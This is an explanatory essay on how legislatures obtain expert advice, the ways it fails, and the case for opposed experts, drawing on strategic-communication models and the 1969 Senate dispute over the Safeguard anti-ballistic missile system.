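# Institutional Safeguards Against Bias and Error in Expert Advice to Legislatures

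## How do legislatures get expert advice, and how does it go wrong?

Expert advice to a legislature is the information and analysis that specialists give elected members to help them debate, amend and vote on laws. Members need it because most of what they vote on lies outside their own knowledge, such as the cost of a pension reform over ten years or the side effects of a vaccine. They can rarely check the advice themselves, so the quality of a law depends partly on whether the adviser was competent and honest. Legislatures have tried two broad ways of guarding against bad advice, both much older than the AI systems that now write some of the briefings. One is to set experts against each other, so that somebody has a reason to look for mistakes. The other is to entrust the work to a single office that serves all parties equally.

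### Where the advice comes from

The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Mapping engagement between parliament and science* combined two surveys and an earlier mapping exercise to cover 85 parliaments. The Union, a world body of national parliaments, found that 79 per cent had a general research service and 60 per cent had a procedure for consulting expert witnesses in committee. Forty per cent had formal arrangements with outside scientific institutions, and only 18 per cent had a dedicated science unit. The United Kingdom had every channel on the Union's list, while Croatia, Madagascar and Monaco had none. These figures show which channels exist, not how often members use them.

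Committee hearings, at which members question invited witnesses, are the most visible channel for expert advice. *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, catalogues 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 US congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018. Executive branch officials were by far the largest group, making up a quarter of the witnesses. Corporations and trade associations supplied about 15 per cent, and universities and think tanks about 8 per cent. In Germany, committees of the federal parliament, the Bundestag, hold expert hearings on significant bills and broadcast them on the parliament's television channel, according to *Recourse to Scientific Knowledge*, part of the Sustainable Governance Indicators, a comparative survey of how well states govern.

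Permanent research and budget offices advise legislatures with less publicity. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects federal revenue, spending and deficits for the US Congress and estimates what proposed laws would cost. The Bundestag's research service writes short summaries of current scientific knowledge for members.

Sweden gathers much of its expert advice on legislation before a bill exists. The government appoints a commission of inquiry, which can be one person or several and may include experts, public officials or politicians, according to the Riksdag's *Makes laws*. The commission's report appears in a public series, and the government sends it to outside bodies, which have at least three months to comment in writing. If a large proportion of the replies are negative, the government may drop the proposal, according to the Government Offices of Sweden. The commission formally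 advises the government, so parliament receives the advice second-hand, after outside bodies have recorded their objections. Norway's parliament can appoint its own commissions but seldom does, according to a Scottish Parliament paper on Scandinavian inquiries.

National academies are self-governing bodies of eminent scientists. Congress incorporated the US National Academy of Sciences in 1863 to investigate any scientific question on which the government wanted advice. The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress* traces Congress's use of outside experts back to 1832, when it assigned a Franklin Institute panel to find out why steamboat boilers kept exploding. The panel reported in 1836, and Congress followed its advice in setting up what became the first federal regulatory agency.

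Government agencies often know more than anybody else about the programmes they run, and legislators resent depending on them. In the years before 1972 a senior Republican on the House Science Committee complained that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". Australia has a similar problem. Its executive has several sources of scientific advice, but the Australian Academy of Science's *How should the Australian Parliament get its science advice?* says that ordinary parliamentarians can rarely use them and that parliament has no dedicated source of its own.

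Finally, lobbyists try to influence law on behalf of clients or members, and a large part of what they offer is information. They provide much of it in private, but some of it at hearings. The witnesses in Ban and colleagues' data include the Ford Motor Company and the Chamber of Commerce, which represents American businesses. A person can therefore be both an expert witness and a lobbyist.

### Seven ways for advice to fail

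**Random error** is the ordinary error of a competent and honest adviser. The adviser's estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and the errors roughly cancel out over the years. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) found that its June 2024 projection of federal revenue for 2025, adjusted for later legislation, was 6 per cent too low, about the average size of its errors since 1983. Errors are much larger in some years, and the office has acknowledged that its May 2022 projection understated the 2023 deficit by 3.9 per cent of gross domestic product, compared with an average error of about 1 per cent.

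Part of the 2025 error came from a change in policy. CBO projected $76 billion in customs duties, but the government collected $195 billion because the Administration raised tariffs after the projection. By long-standing agreement with the budget committees, CBO does not guess at policy changes that the Administration has not officially announced. Better forecasting would not stop a member from misreading the projection as a prediction of what will happen.

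**An interested adviser** gains or loses by the answer. Such an adviser can usually bias the advice without lying, by choosing which true facts to mention. According to the political scientist Nelson Polsby, quoted in The New Atlantis, members of Congress grew uneasy around the time of the Vietnam War about "massaged numbers" from the presidential branch and began hiring their own analysts. Studies of interested advice can have the same problem. The Heritage Foundation's *Congressional Hearings and the Culture of Spending* concluded that people who depend on federal money dominate congressional hearings. Heritage is a conservative think tank that argues for lower federal spending. Its finding may well be right, but a careful reader would also want an independent count.

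**Selection by the person advised** can mislead even when every witness is honest. Davis (2015) wrote in *House Committee Hearings*, a guide for congressional staff, that committees sometimes try to have all reasonable views represented and sometimes invite only witnesses with particular views. The committee chair makes the final decision on most invitations. Ban and colleagues found that committees call more academics, think-tank researchers and officials when they are exploring a subject without a bill, and more labour unions, trade associations and membership groups once there is a bill. Committees also call fewer executive-branch officials when the other party holds the presidency, which Ban and colleagues attribute to partisan incentives. The invitation records are consistent with that explanation but cannot directly show a chair's motives. Some of the shift towards unions and trade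 groups may reflect a reasonable wish to hear from the people a bill would affect. In Germany, too, there is occasional concern that parties pick experts for their views.

**Shared assumptions** produce correlated errors, mistakes that advisers tend to make together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The Congressional Budget Office's *CBO's Economic Forecasting Record* (2023) compares CBO's forecasts with the Blue Chip consensus, an average of about 50 private forecasts. If 50 forecasters of equal skill erred independently, averaging their forecasts would divide the typical error by the square root of 50, or about seven. But the consensus did no better than CBO alone. For two-year forecasts of economic growth, both had a typical error (a root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large misses) of 1.3 percentage points.

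Some of that shared error comes from shocks such as the coronavirus pandemic, which hardly any forecaster could have foreseen and which can't fairly be blamed on assumptions. The errors on interest rates are harder to excuse. In five-year forecasts made between 1983 and 2018, when rates were on a long downward trend, CBO overestimated the rate on three-month Treasury bills by 1.2 percentage points on average, the Administration by 0.8 and the private consensus by 1.3. A legislator who compared the three forecasts would have been reassured by their agreement, even though all of them tended to be too high.

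**Pressure towards consensus** arises within a group. Swedish commissions have traditionally mixed government and opposition politicians with academics and interest groups. Dahlström, Lundberg and Pronin's *The Swedish Commissions of Inquiry 1990‒2016* credits this broad membership with negotiating compromises and bringing in different perspectives. But experts may bargain over a finding as politicians bargain over a tax rate, and sign a sentence vague enough for everyone to accept. Removing the politicians may not help. *The dramatic decline of parliamentary commissions*, from the Swedish research institute SNS, raises the concern that with fewer politicians on commissions, conflict moves to later stages, where there is less opportunity for careful analysis.

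**Overconfidence** means claiming more certainty than the forecaster's record supports, even if the forecast turns out to be right. In February 2023 CBO's central estimate for economic growth over the next five years was 1.9 per cent a year. Based on the size of its past errors, CBO estimated about a two-in-three chance that growth would average between 0.6 and 3.1 per cent. Growth of 1 per cent would miss the central estimate but fall within that range, so it would not show that CBO was overconfident. An adviser who had given only the 1.9 per cent figure, or a range half as wide with the same odds, would have been overconfident.

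**Value judgements presented as facts** are the hardest failure to spot, because the factual part may be correct. Suppose a toxicologist estimates that a chemical in drinking water will cause one extra case of cancer for every million people who drink it for a lifetime. That is a factual claim, which other toxicologists can test. If the toxicologist then tells a committee that the water is "safe", the toxicologist has also decided that one case in a million is acceptable. Members were elected to make that decision, and they may not notice that an adviser has made it for them.

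These failures need different remedies. Adding advisers reduces random error but does little to correct an assumption they all share. If the same chair picks the extra advisers, the advice may look better supported without being so.

### Three adversarial safeguards and the neutral adviser

An adversarial procedure is any arrangement that gives someone the task or the incentive to contest advice before anyone relies on it. Whoever then weighs the competing claims is the judge, and in a legislature the members usually fill that role.

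Many legislatures already have a mild form of this. Under the "minority witness rule" of the US House of Representatives, the minority party on a committee may call witnesses of its own choice on at least one day of a hearing if a majority of its members ask the chair before the hearing ends. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025) sets out the current wording. Congress adopted the rule in 1970 after a joint committee recommended it as a "minimum safeguard", according to an earlier edition of the report. The rule gives the chair less control over who testifies, but it does not require the two sides' witnesses to answer each other. Austria goes further and lets every party nominate experts. Even so, Sustainable Governance Indicators' *Are parliamentary committees able to summon experts for committee meetings?* concludes that independent experts have little influence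 there, because party discipline and the cabinet's control of the majority settle most votes.

Three more demanding procedures try to make the disagreement itself informative.

A competing panel is a second expert group that answers the same question separately from the first. Its main purpose is to counter shared assumptions and biased selection, but it can also expose plain mistakes. Its value depends on how separate the panels are, because two groups appointed by the same minister, or relying on the same data and model, may make the same mistake.

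A minority report is a reasoned dissent by members of an expert body, published with the majority's conclusions. It works against pressure towards consensus, because members who disagree no longer have to choose between signing and resigning. It also works against overconfidence, because readers learn that the evidence did not persuade some informed people. If the dissenters accept the majority's facts but reject its conclusion, their report can also reveal an unstated value judgement. It does not help with an error that every member shares.

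In a formal expert debate, experts state, challenge and defend factual claims before a judge under fixed rules. The procedure most clearly helps against advisers with a stake in the outcome, because an opponent has every reason to raise the facts they left out. Cross-examination should also expose overconfidence, and a rule that admits only factual claims forces the debaters to set values aside. The procedure works best when the judge or an opponent can check the support for a claim, because otherwise the better speaker may win.

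All three carry a risk of false balance, which means presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. The Australian Academy of Science warns that "sowing doubt is both simple and potent", and a lobbyist with a weak case would benefit from a guaranteed place on a second panel.

The main alternative is the neutral adviser, an office that serves all parties and gives them one balanced account. Examples are CBO and the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress closed in 1995. A neutral adviser addresses interest and selection at the source, because its staff have no client to please and no single committee chair picks them for the occasion. A permanent office can also publish its errors year after year, as CBO does, which helps with random error and overconfidence. Its weak point is shared assumptions, because one office will usually offer only one set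 of them, and its good reputation makes members less inclined to ask for another.

### Why a legislature is neither a court nor a ministry

The adversarial safeguards borrow much from the courtroom, but legislatures lack many of the conditions that make them work there. In a common-law trial, the opposing parties choose the witnesses, and the judge or jury should have no stake in the result. In a committee, the chair who weighs the evidence may also have chosen most of the witnesses and sponsored the bill. Legislatures also differ from ministries, where officials work for a minister with a political programme and can filter advice on its way up or send it back with questions. A legislature has hundreds of members (650 in the British House of Commons), and its organised parties want opposite things from the same briefing, which has to be usable both by the government defending a bill and by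 the opposition attacking it.

Legislators also have little time to question witnesses. According to *House Rules Which Govern the Committee Hearing Process*, each member of a US House committee is entitled to five minutes of questions for each witness, but in practice the five minutes usually cover a whole panel. The average number of witnesses per House hearing also fell from 17.1 in 1977–78 to 4.2 in 2015–16, according to LegBranch's *House committees are hearing from fewer witnesses and that hurts public policy*. With fewer witnesses, there is less chance that one will know what is wrong with another's testimony, although each could in principle be examined more closely.

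Judges normally have to explain their decisions, and a higher court can overturn a decision if the reasons are bad. Legislators do not have to explain their votes, and no one can appeal a vote because a member ignored or misunderstood expert advice. Members are also entitled to accept all of the advice and still vote the other way because the bill would hurt their constituents, so a vote against the advice is poor evidence that the advice failed. An adversarial procedure in a legislature has to rely on weaker pressures, mostly the chance that a rival party, a journalist or a voter will notice the published disagreement and ask about it.

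## Why might opposed experts give better advice than one?

Since about 1980 economists have studied biased advice with small mathematical models in which an adviser knows something that a decision maker does not and the two want different things. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of these models into two families. In one, claims are verifiable, so the adviser can hold evidence back but cannot fake it. In the other, called cheap talk, the adviser can say anything without penalty. A committee witness usually makes both kinds of claim. An opponent can check a table from a published trial, but nobody can look up the witness's private judgement that an industry will adapt within three years.

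In both families of models, people pursue their own interests and foresee how others will respond. The solution is an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which nobody can do better by changing only their own actions. Real legislators and experts are less calculating, so the results are best read as an account of incentives.

### When the evidence can be checked

Suppose a committee is deciding whether to fund a job-training scheme that has been tested in ten equally good trials. In four of them, the scheme raised the share of participants with jobs by 5 percentage points. In the other six it made no difference, so the average effect is 2 points. The company that runs the scheme has all ten trials but shows the committee only the four that found an improvement. Every number in its submission is true, but a committee that takes the submission at face value will expect an increase of 5 points.

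A sceptical committee could sometimes work out the truth without an opposing expert. Suppose it knows that ten trials exist and that the company has them all. A company with five good trials would show all five, so if the company shows only four, the committee can count the other six as failures. This is why Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between advisers may be unnecessary if the decision maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the subject and the advisers' preferences.

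Few committees know how many trials a company has run, and a committee that thinks there may have been only four cannot infer anything from the absence of the others. Adding a second interested adviser may not solve the problem. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally sufficient when the decision maker is naive or poorly informed. A rival training company will reveal the six failures, but both companies will withhold a study showing that the benefits of all such training, including their own, fade within a year.

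Competition between advisers works much better when their interests are opposed enough that whatever one wants to hide, the other wants to show. A taxpayers' group that wants the money left unspent has a reason to produce the six failed trials and the study of fading benefits. The committee then only has to average the results, without guessing at anyone's motives. Milgrom and Roberts found a similar benefit when the decision maker is trying to advance the advisers' welfare. In that case, a decision based on partial evidence will leave at least one adviser worse off than the full evidence would, and that adviser has a reason to speak up.

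### Why two advocates may search harder than one investigator

In the training example, the trials already existed, but often someone has to look for the evidence. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) asked whether one neutral investigator or two partisan ones would search harder. Their argument depends on how the investigators are rewarded, as an example with invented numbers shows.

A legislature may tighten a pesticide rule, loosen it or leave it alone. Evidence may exist for tightening, for loosening or for both. If both kinds are found, they cancel out and the rule stays as it is. Searching for either kind costs $10,000 and succeeds 40 per cent of the time. The legislature cannot see how hard experts search, so it pays them a bonus that depends on its final decision.

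With two advocates, one earns a bonus if the rule ends up tighter and the other if it ends up looser. Each earns the bonus only by finding evidence when the other finds none, which happens 24 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.6). A bonus of about $41,700 is therefore just enough to make each search worthwhile, and the legislature expects to pay a total of $20,000, which equals the cost of the two searches.

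A single investigator must receive the bonus for a change in either direction, because a bonus for leaving the rule alone would reward doing nothing. An investigator who searches only one side has a 40 per cent chance of causing a change. Searching both sides raises that chance only to 48 per cent, because evidence from the second search often offsets evidence from the first. The second search costs the investigator $10,000 of work, so the bonus must be $125,000 for the extra 8 percentage points to cover it, and the legislature should expect to pay $60,000 on average. If each search succeeded at least half the time, the second would not raise the chance of a change, and no bonus of this kind would lead the investigator to search both sides.

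The lone investigator, after finding both kinds of evidence, also has a motive to hide one kind to collect a reward. An advocate would hide unwelcome evidence too, but the opposing advocate is looking for it.

The weak point in this argument is the bonus, because a legislature could instead pay for the evidence itself, whatever it then decided. *Partisan Advocates* extends the model to contracts of that kind and still finds partisans cheaper to hire than impartial agents, especially when they act as advocates. But analysts at a parliamentary research service draw a salary, and many of them presumably care about being right. An office that publishes its own errors, as the Congressional Budget Office does, gives its staff another reason to search for evidence, which the pesticide example leaves out. The model is more worrying for an inquiry whose members expect credit only if the law changes.

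### When the judge has only the adviser's word

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied claims that nobody can check. In a simple version, the right answer is a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of a flood-defence fund that a town needs, and every value is equally likely. The committee wants to choose exactly that number, and its loss is the square of the amount by which it misses. The adviser, who comes from the agency that would build the defences, knows the number but wants the committee to choose a figure 0.1 higher. The adviser's loss is the square of the gap between the committee's choice and that higher figure.

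The committee cannot believe an exact report here. If it took the adviser's figure at face value, the adviser would add 0.1. If it learned to subtract 0.1, the adviser would add 0.2, and so on. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium the adviser effectively divides the range into intervals and reveals only which one contains the true value.

With a bias of 0.1 there can be at most two intervals. Call the boundary between them *c*. A committee that hears "below *c*" does best to choose the middle of the lower interval, *c*/2. If it hears "above *c*" it chooses the middle of the upper one, (1 + *c*)/2. For the adviser to have no reason to lie, an adviser who knows that the truth is exactly *c* must be indifferent between the two messages. That adviser would like the committee to choose *c* + 0.1, which must therefore lie halfway between the two choices:

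*c* + 0.1 = ½ [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2] = *c*/2 + 0.25

This gives *c* = 0.3. The adviser can credibly say only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the committee responds with 0.15 or 0.65. For example, if the truth is 0.2, the adviser wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65.

A third interval will not fit. The same condition makes each interval longer than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4, so three intervals would total more than 1.2 on a scale of length 1. With a bias of 0.02, five intervals would fit, and with a bias of 0.25 or more, the adviser can convey nothing. The lowest interval is always the shortest, so an adviser known to want more money is most informative when saying that little is needed.

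Even this crude message is worth having. Numbers spread evenly over an interval of length *L* have a variance of *L*²/12. Before the adviser speaks, the variance is 1/12, or 0.083. Afterwards the truth is in the lower interval with probability 0.3 and in the upper one with probability 0.7, so the remaining variance is on average

0.3 × 0.3²/12 + 0.7 × 0.7²/12 = 0.37/12 ≈ 0.031

In the best case, a biased adviser's unsupported advice removes about 63 per cent of the committee's uncertainty. The model also has an equilibrium in which the advice carries no information and the committee ignores it.

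The vagueness also hurts the adviser, whose average loss is 0.031 plus the square of the bias, or 0.041. An adviser who could commit to telling the exact truth would lose only 0.01. Experts with an interest in the outcome can therefore gain from rules that make them credible.

Crawford and Sobel published the theorem behind this work in 1982, and economists built on it for almost forty years. In 2021, Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* showed that part of the published proof was wrong, though the theorem itself was correct.

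### Adding a second expert

In the flood-defence example, the committee could do better by letting the adviser decide. The decision would always be off by 0.1, and the committee's loss would be 0.01 instead of 0.031. Something similar may explain why legislatures sometimes limit their own power to amend bills.

Gilligan and Krehbiel (1989) modelled a legislative committee as two experts with opposed biases who advise the full chamber. Under an open rule, the chamber hears their advice and can then pass any bill it likes. Under a closed rule, it must choose between a committee member's bill and the status quo. Experts have more reason to use what they know when drafting a bill if the chamber cannot rewrite it, but the bill will favour their own interests. More extreme experts convey less information under either rule. *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (2018) sets out these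 predictions and reports a laboratory test that broadly supports them.

In *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules* (2001), Krishna and Morgan compared the open rule, which allows amendments to a committee's bill, with the closed rule, which forbids them. They showed that if the committee's members differ, the open rule can bring out all their information, while the closed rule always loses some. If the members are alike, every rule loses information, but the closed rule loses less than the open one. Restricting amendments therefore mainly helps when a committee is one-sided, and a chamber with opposed experts need not do it.

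*A model of expertise* (2001) examines when a second opinion is worth having. In its model, two experts know the truth and speak in turn. If both lean the same way, the decision maker never gains by consulting both rather than one. Suppose the town needs 0.5 and the first expert says 0.6. A second expert with the same bias also wants 0.6 and has no reason to object.

Krishna and Morgan found that consulting two experts instead of one always helps if they lean in opposite directions. Suppose the finance ministry joins the flood-defence hearing and wants a figure 0.1 too low. The committee announces that it will adopt the building agency's figure unless the ministry names one at least 0.2 lower, in which case it will adopt the ministry's. The town again needs 0.5, so the ministry wants 0.4. If the agency says 0.5, the ministry can only name 0.3 or less, which is no closer to 0.4, so it gains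 nothing by speaking. If the agency says 0.6, the ministry can name 0.4 and get exactly what it wants. That leaves the agency 0.2 away from the 0.6 it wanted, while telling the truth would have left it only 0.1 away.

The rule fails near the bottom of the scale. If the town needs 0.05 and the agency says 0.15, the ministry cannot name a figure 0.2 lower. Krishna and Morgan proved that no equilibrium reveals everything the experts know when each speaks only once. They also showed that a longer debate, in which the first expert can rebut the second, may reveal all of it.

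More strangely, the rule has the committee adopt 0.4 after an objection, although a committee that understood the ministry's bias would guess 0.5. Many results about several experts share this weakness, because they depend on what the judge believes after hearing reports that honest experts would never have given. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) point out in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* that the theory hardly restricts those beliefs. If the judge would not carry out the threatened response to such reports, the experts have less reason to tell the truth.

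The order in which experts speak also matters. Ambrus and Takahashi show that two experts with the same bias can reveal everything if they report at the same time and the judge acts on the lower of their two figures. If one expert honestly says 0.5, the other gains nothing by saying 0.6 and loses by saying 0.4. This does not work when the experts speak in turn, because the second can hear the first exaggerate and do the same. A legislature that must rely on like-minded advisers should therefore collect their reports separately. Even that will fail if the advisers can agree on a figure beforehand, as two members of the same trade association easily could.

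*A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise* challenges the case for opposed experts more directly. In its model, two experts each propose a decision, and a decision maker who knows little must pick one of the proposals. A second expert can help even when that expert is as biased as the first or more so, but the decision maker prefers experts with equal biases to experts with opposite ones. So the case for opposed experts is strongest when the decision maker can combine what they say, and weaker when a legislator must back one report or the other.

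### Several questions at once

Biased experts can be more useful when a bill raises more than one question, as most do. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, showed that when two or more experts advise on a policy with several dimensions, the policymaker can usually learn everything they know, however large the conflict of interest.

Ambrus and Takahashi illustrate the idea with a budget that a policymaker must divide between education, the military and health care. A left-wing analyst wants too much for education, a right-wing analyst wants too much for the military, and neither is biased about health. The policymaker should ask each analyst about the area the other favours. Suppose the best division of 100 is 40 for education, 25 for the military and 35 for health. The policymaker takes the education figure from the right-wing analyst and the military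 figure from the left-wing analyst, and gives the rest to health. The left-wing analyst wants more for education but can't get it by misreporting the military figure, because that would only move money between the military and health, and the analyst agrees with the policymaker about how to divide money between those two. A legislature could apply the same principle by asking each witness about the part of a bill in which the witness has no stake.

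The scheme can fail because budgets have limits. If the left-wing analyst says the military needs 25 and the right-wing analyst says education needs 90, the total is 115. The policymaker can tell that somebody has lied but not who, and still has to choose a budget. Ambrus and Takahashi show that if the biases are large and point in different enough directions, no response keeps both analysts honest. Full revelation remains possible if the two biases together are no more than half the greatest distance between any two possible truths. The flood-defence hearing would meet this condition if both sides reported at the same time, since the biases add up to 0.2 and half the scale is 0.5.

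Ambrus and Takahashi also tried a stricter standard, which rules out beliefs that change sharply when two reports differ only slightly. Full revelation then becomes much rarer. With two policy dimensions and a range of possible truths that has a smooth edge, full revelation is impossible however small the biases are, unless they point the same way. But two experts can still convey some information however large their biases are, provided the biases are not in completely opposite directions, whereas a single expert with a large enough bias on a single question conveys none.

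*On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Levy and Razin, 2007) identifies another limit, which is that what an expert says about one question often reveals something about another. An analyst's estimate of how many wounded soldiers will need treatment affects both the military budget and the health budget, so an analyst with a stake in either has a reason to skew it. Questions in real bills often overlap in this way, so Battaglini's result is probably more useful for deciding how to question witnesses than for predicting how much they will reveal.

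### Advisers who make the same mistake

The cheap-talk models above mostly assume that experts know the truth but might not tell it. Honest experts can also be wrong, and then the value of a second opinion depends on whether the two experts tend to be wrong in the same cases.

Suppose *n* advisers each estimate the same quantity. Their errors average zero and have variance σ², and the correlation between any two advisers' errors is ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the sum of the errors is *n*σ², plus *n*(*n* − 1) terms of ρσ² for the pairs (each pair counts twice). Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

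σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*

If ρ is 0, this is σ²/*n*, so ten advisers cut the variance to a tenth. If ρ is 0.5, ten advisers cut it only to 0.55σ², about as much as 1.8 independent advisers would. The table gives the equivalent number of independent advisers for each group.

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | 2 advisers | 10 advisers | 100 advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
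| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Two advisers whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are exactly as informative as ten whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. At 0.5, no number of advisers is more informative than two independent ones. A legislature with money for more advice will therefore often gain more from one adviser who uses different data and methods than from several who resemble those it already has. The same applies to asking several AI models, to the extent that they make the same mistakes.

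The formula also helps explain why the average of about 50 private forecasts did no better than the Congressional Budget Office alone. If each private forecaster were about as accurate as the office and the correlation were 0.9, averaging 50 of them would reduce the typical error by only about 5 per cent. The formula covers only errors that average zero, so averaging could not have removed the upward bias that the forecasters shared on interest rates.

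Experts with opposed interests can still make the same errors. A union and an employers' federation may disagree about everything in a pensions bill and still rely on the same life-expectancy tables. If the tables are wrong, neither has any reason to look for the mistake unless it hurts its own case. An opposing adviser makes shared errors less likely only if it looks for evidence that the first adviser did not use.

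### What the results require

The case for opposed experts depends first on their interests conflicting on the question at hand. Two hospitals that compete for patients may both want a larger health budget, so on that question they count as one adviser. Some questions have a natural advocate on only one side. If a tariff protects a small industry at a slight cost to every consumer, the industry will send someone to the hearing, but few consumers have enough at stake to do the same. The legislature may then have to appoint and pay an expert for the other side.

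The two sides also need comparable resources. In the job-training case, suppose the taxpayers' group can afford to track down only two of the six failed trials. The committee then sees four successes and two failures and expects an effect of 3.3 points, when the true average is 2. It may also be more confident in this wrong estimate because it has heard both sides.

Money will not help an opponent who has no access to the evidence. If the company never published the six failed trials, the taxpayers' group can only say that there may be unpublished trials, and the committee cannot check that. If a public register listed every trial before it started, the opponent would know what to ask for, and the committee would know how many trials to expect and could draw its own conclusion if some were missing.

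Finally, the judge has to be able to follow the argument and want the right answer. The models generally assume that the judge wants the right answer, but a committee chair who sponsored the bill may prefer not to learn that it will fail. Following the argument can be difficult even when the evidence is simple. Suppose nine of the ten trials had found no effect and one had found an effect of 5 points, so the average was 0.5. The company presents its one trial and the taxpayers' group presents its nine. A committee that gives the two sides equal weight will expect 2.5 points, five times the actual average.

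## What have competing expert panels achieved?

The theory supports using opposed experts when their interests conflict, both sides have access to the evidence and the judge can follow the argument. A 1969 dispute in the US Senate over the anti-ballistic missile (ABM), a weapon meant to shoot down incoming nuclear warheads, met the first condition fully and the other two only in part. Within about two years, the dispute produced three rival bodies of expert opinion: outside scientists testified against the government's plan, the Defense Department appointed a panel of supporters and opponents, and a professional society reviewed how the witnesses had behaved. In each case, both the choice of experts and the choice of question mattered.

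### How the Senate came to hear two sides

Scientists inside the government had advised against missile defence for years, mostly in private. In January 1967 President Johnson met all the past and current presidential science advisers and directors of defence research and asked whether a nationwide defence against Soviet missiles would work and whether to build it. Doty (1972), in *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?*, reports that they answered no without dissent, although a minority favoured a thin defence against China. That September the Administration announced a thin defence anyway, called Sentinel, and Congress soon funded it with little debate. The Senate Armed Services Committee heard no opposing witnesses at its 1968 hearings.

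Public opposition grew when the Army began acquiring land for missile sites near Boston, Chicago and other cities. In March 1969 the new President, Richard Nixon, regrouped essentially the same weapons into a system called Safeguard. Its main purpose was to protect Minuteman, the 1,000 land-based missiles that the United States could use to retaliate against a Soviet attack.

This time a subcommittee of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee called scientists who opposed the plan, including several former presidential science advisers. Supporters of the Administration organised too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971) attributes much of their case to Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician turned strategist. The Federation sided firmly with the opponents, so its newsletter is more reliable on what each side did than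 on which side was right. The newsletter also reprints part of a letter in which the Secretary of the Army wanted "nongovernment scientists" to answer the critics and promised those scientists "all possible assistance".

Doty concludes that by 1969 none of the experts was neutral. Even Richard Garwin, a government science adviser whom the Federation presented as a non-participant, had publicly opposed Sentinel and sent senators a letter against Safeguard.

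### Five per cent or 25 per cent

The Administration first had to show that the Minuteman missiles were in danger. In May 1969 John Foster, the Defense Department's director of research, said that possibly "fewer than 100" of more than 1,000 US missiles would survive a Soviet attack in 1975. The Press' *Effect Of Nuclear Attack Estimated* (1969) reported his assumption that the Soviet Union could have 500 large SS-9 missiles by then, each with three warheads.

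Wohlstetter calculated that about 5 per cent of the missiles would remain intact. George Rathjens, a former head of weapons evaluation at the Pentagon who opposed Safeguard, put the figure at about 25 per cent. Doty remarks that such a calculation needs only high-school mathematics. An example with partly invented numbers shows how two competent people could get such different answers.

Suppose the attacker sends 1,500 warheads against 1,000 silos, so that half the silos face one warhead and half face two. One warhead in five fails on the way. A warhead that arrives has a 95 per cent chance of destroying its silo, which is the figure Doty attributes to Wohlstetter. Each warhead sent therefore has a 76 per cent chance of success (0.8 × 0.95), and the expected number of surviving missiles is

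500 × 0.24 + 500 × 0.24² ≈ 149

Now suppose the attacker can see which warheads have failed and send others in their place, a tactic known as reprogramming. The 1,200 working warheads are enough to hit every silo once and 200 of them twice. The expected number of survivors falls to

800 × 0.05 + 200 × 0.05² ≈ 41

If the warheads are smaller or less accurate, more of the missiles survive. The table adds a case in which an arriving warhead destroys its target silo only 80 per cent of the time.

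| Chance that an arriving warhead destroys its silo | Survivors without reprogramming | Survivors with full reprogramming |
|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 149 | 41 |
| 80 per cent | 245 | 168 |

Changing two assumptions is enough to move the answer from about 4 per cent to about 25, although these calculations are not the experts' own. A senator who averaged Wohlstetter's and Rathjens's figures would have got 15 per cent without knowing which assumptions to ask about.

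Reprogramming became the most contested of those assumptions. Wohlstetter testified that well-known methods could replace a large proportion of failures. Rathjens replied that he knew of no reason to think the Soviet Union used them, and did not believe the United States did. Garwin added in *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972), a collection of letters about the dispute, that the Pentagon had considered such a scheme for Minuteman and rejected it. Doty thought the tactic very unlikely because the attacker would have to choose and retarget standby missiles within seconds.

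Two of Wohlstetter's defenders, Amoretta Hoeber and David McGarvey, wrote in the same collection that reprogramming was never the central issue. Wohlstetter had also assumed that each SS-9 carried a larger number of one-megaton warheads, the size Rathjens used, and got essentially the same result without reprogramming. Hoeber and McGarvey say his opponents never answered that calculation. If so, the opponents were attacking the weaker of two arguments for the same conclusion.

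The format did little to reveal such gaps. Davis (1973) records that the two men first clashed in hearings before the Senate Armed Services Committee and then in letters to the *New York Times*. Nobody required them to fill in the same table of assumptions. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, later cited the dispute as a warning. It reported a review committee's finding that the contradictory conclusions came from different assumptions about enemy capabilities, weapon yields and target vulnerability, and that these differences had not been evident during the debate.

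GAO had found the same problem in a less famous case. The Navy and a contractor each compared the Condor, a weapon under development, with a competing system already in service, part of which the contractor had developed. Both studies used the same basic data and similar methods, but they reached opposite conclusions because they assumed different targets, enemy defences, strike forces and tactics. Readers of the competing studies got two answers but no explanation of why they differed. A sensitivity analysis, which shows how much a result changes when an assumption changes, would have helped. GAO found that 49 per cent of the military models it sampled had never had one.

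### Two arguments that seldom met

Whether to build Safeguard depended on more than the number of surviving missiles. Doty separates the decision into three questions: whether the United States needed to protect its missiles, whether Safeguard would protect them, and whether having the system would bring political benefits worth its price and risk. Supporters concentrated on the need and opponents on whether the system would work. Hardly anyone seriously challenged the Administration's political argument that Safeguard would be a bargaining chip in arms talks with the Soviet Union.

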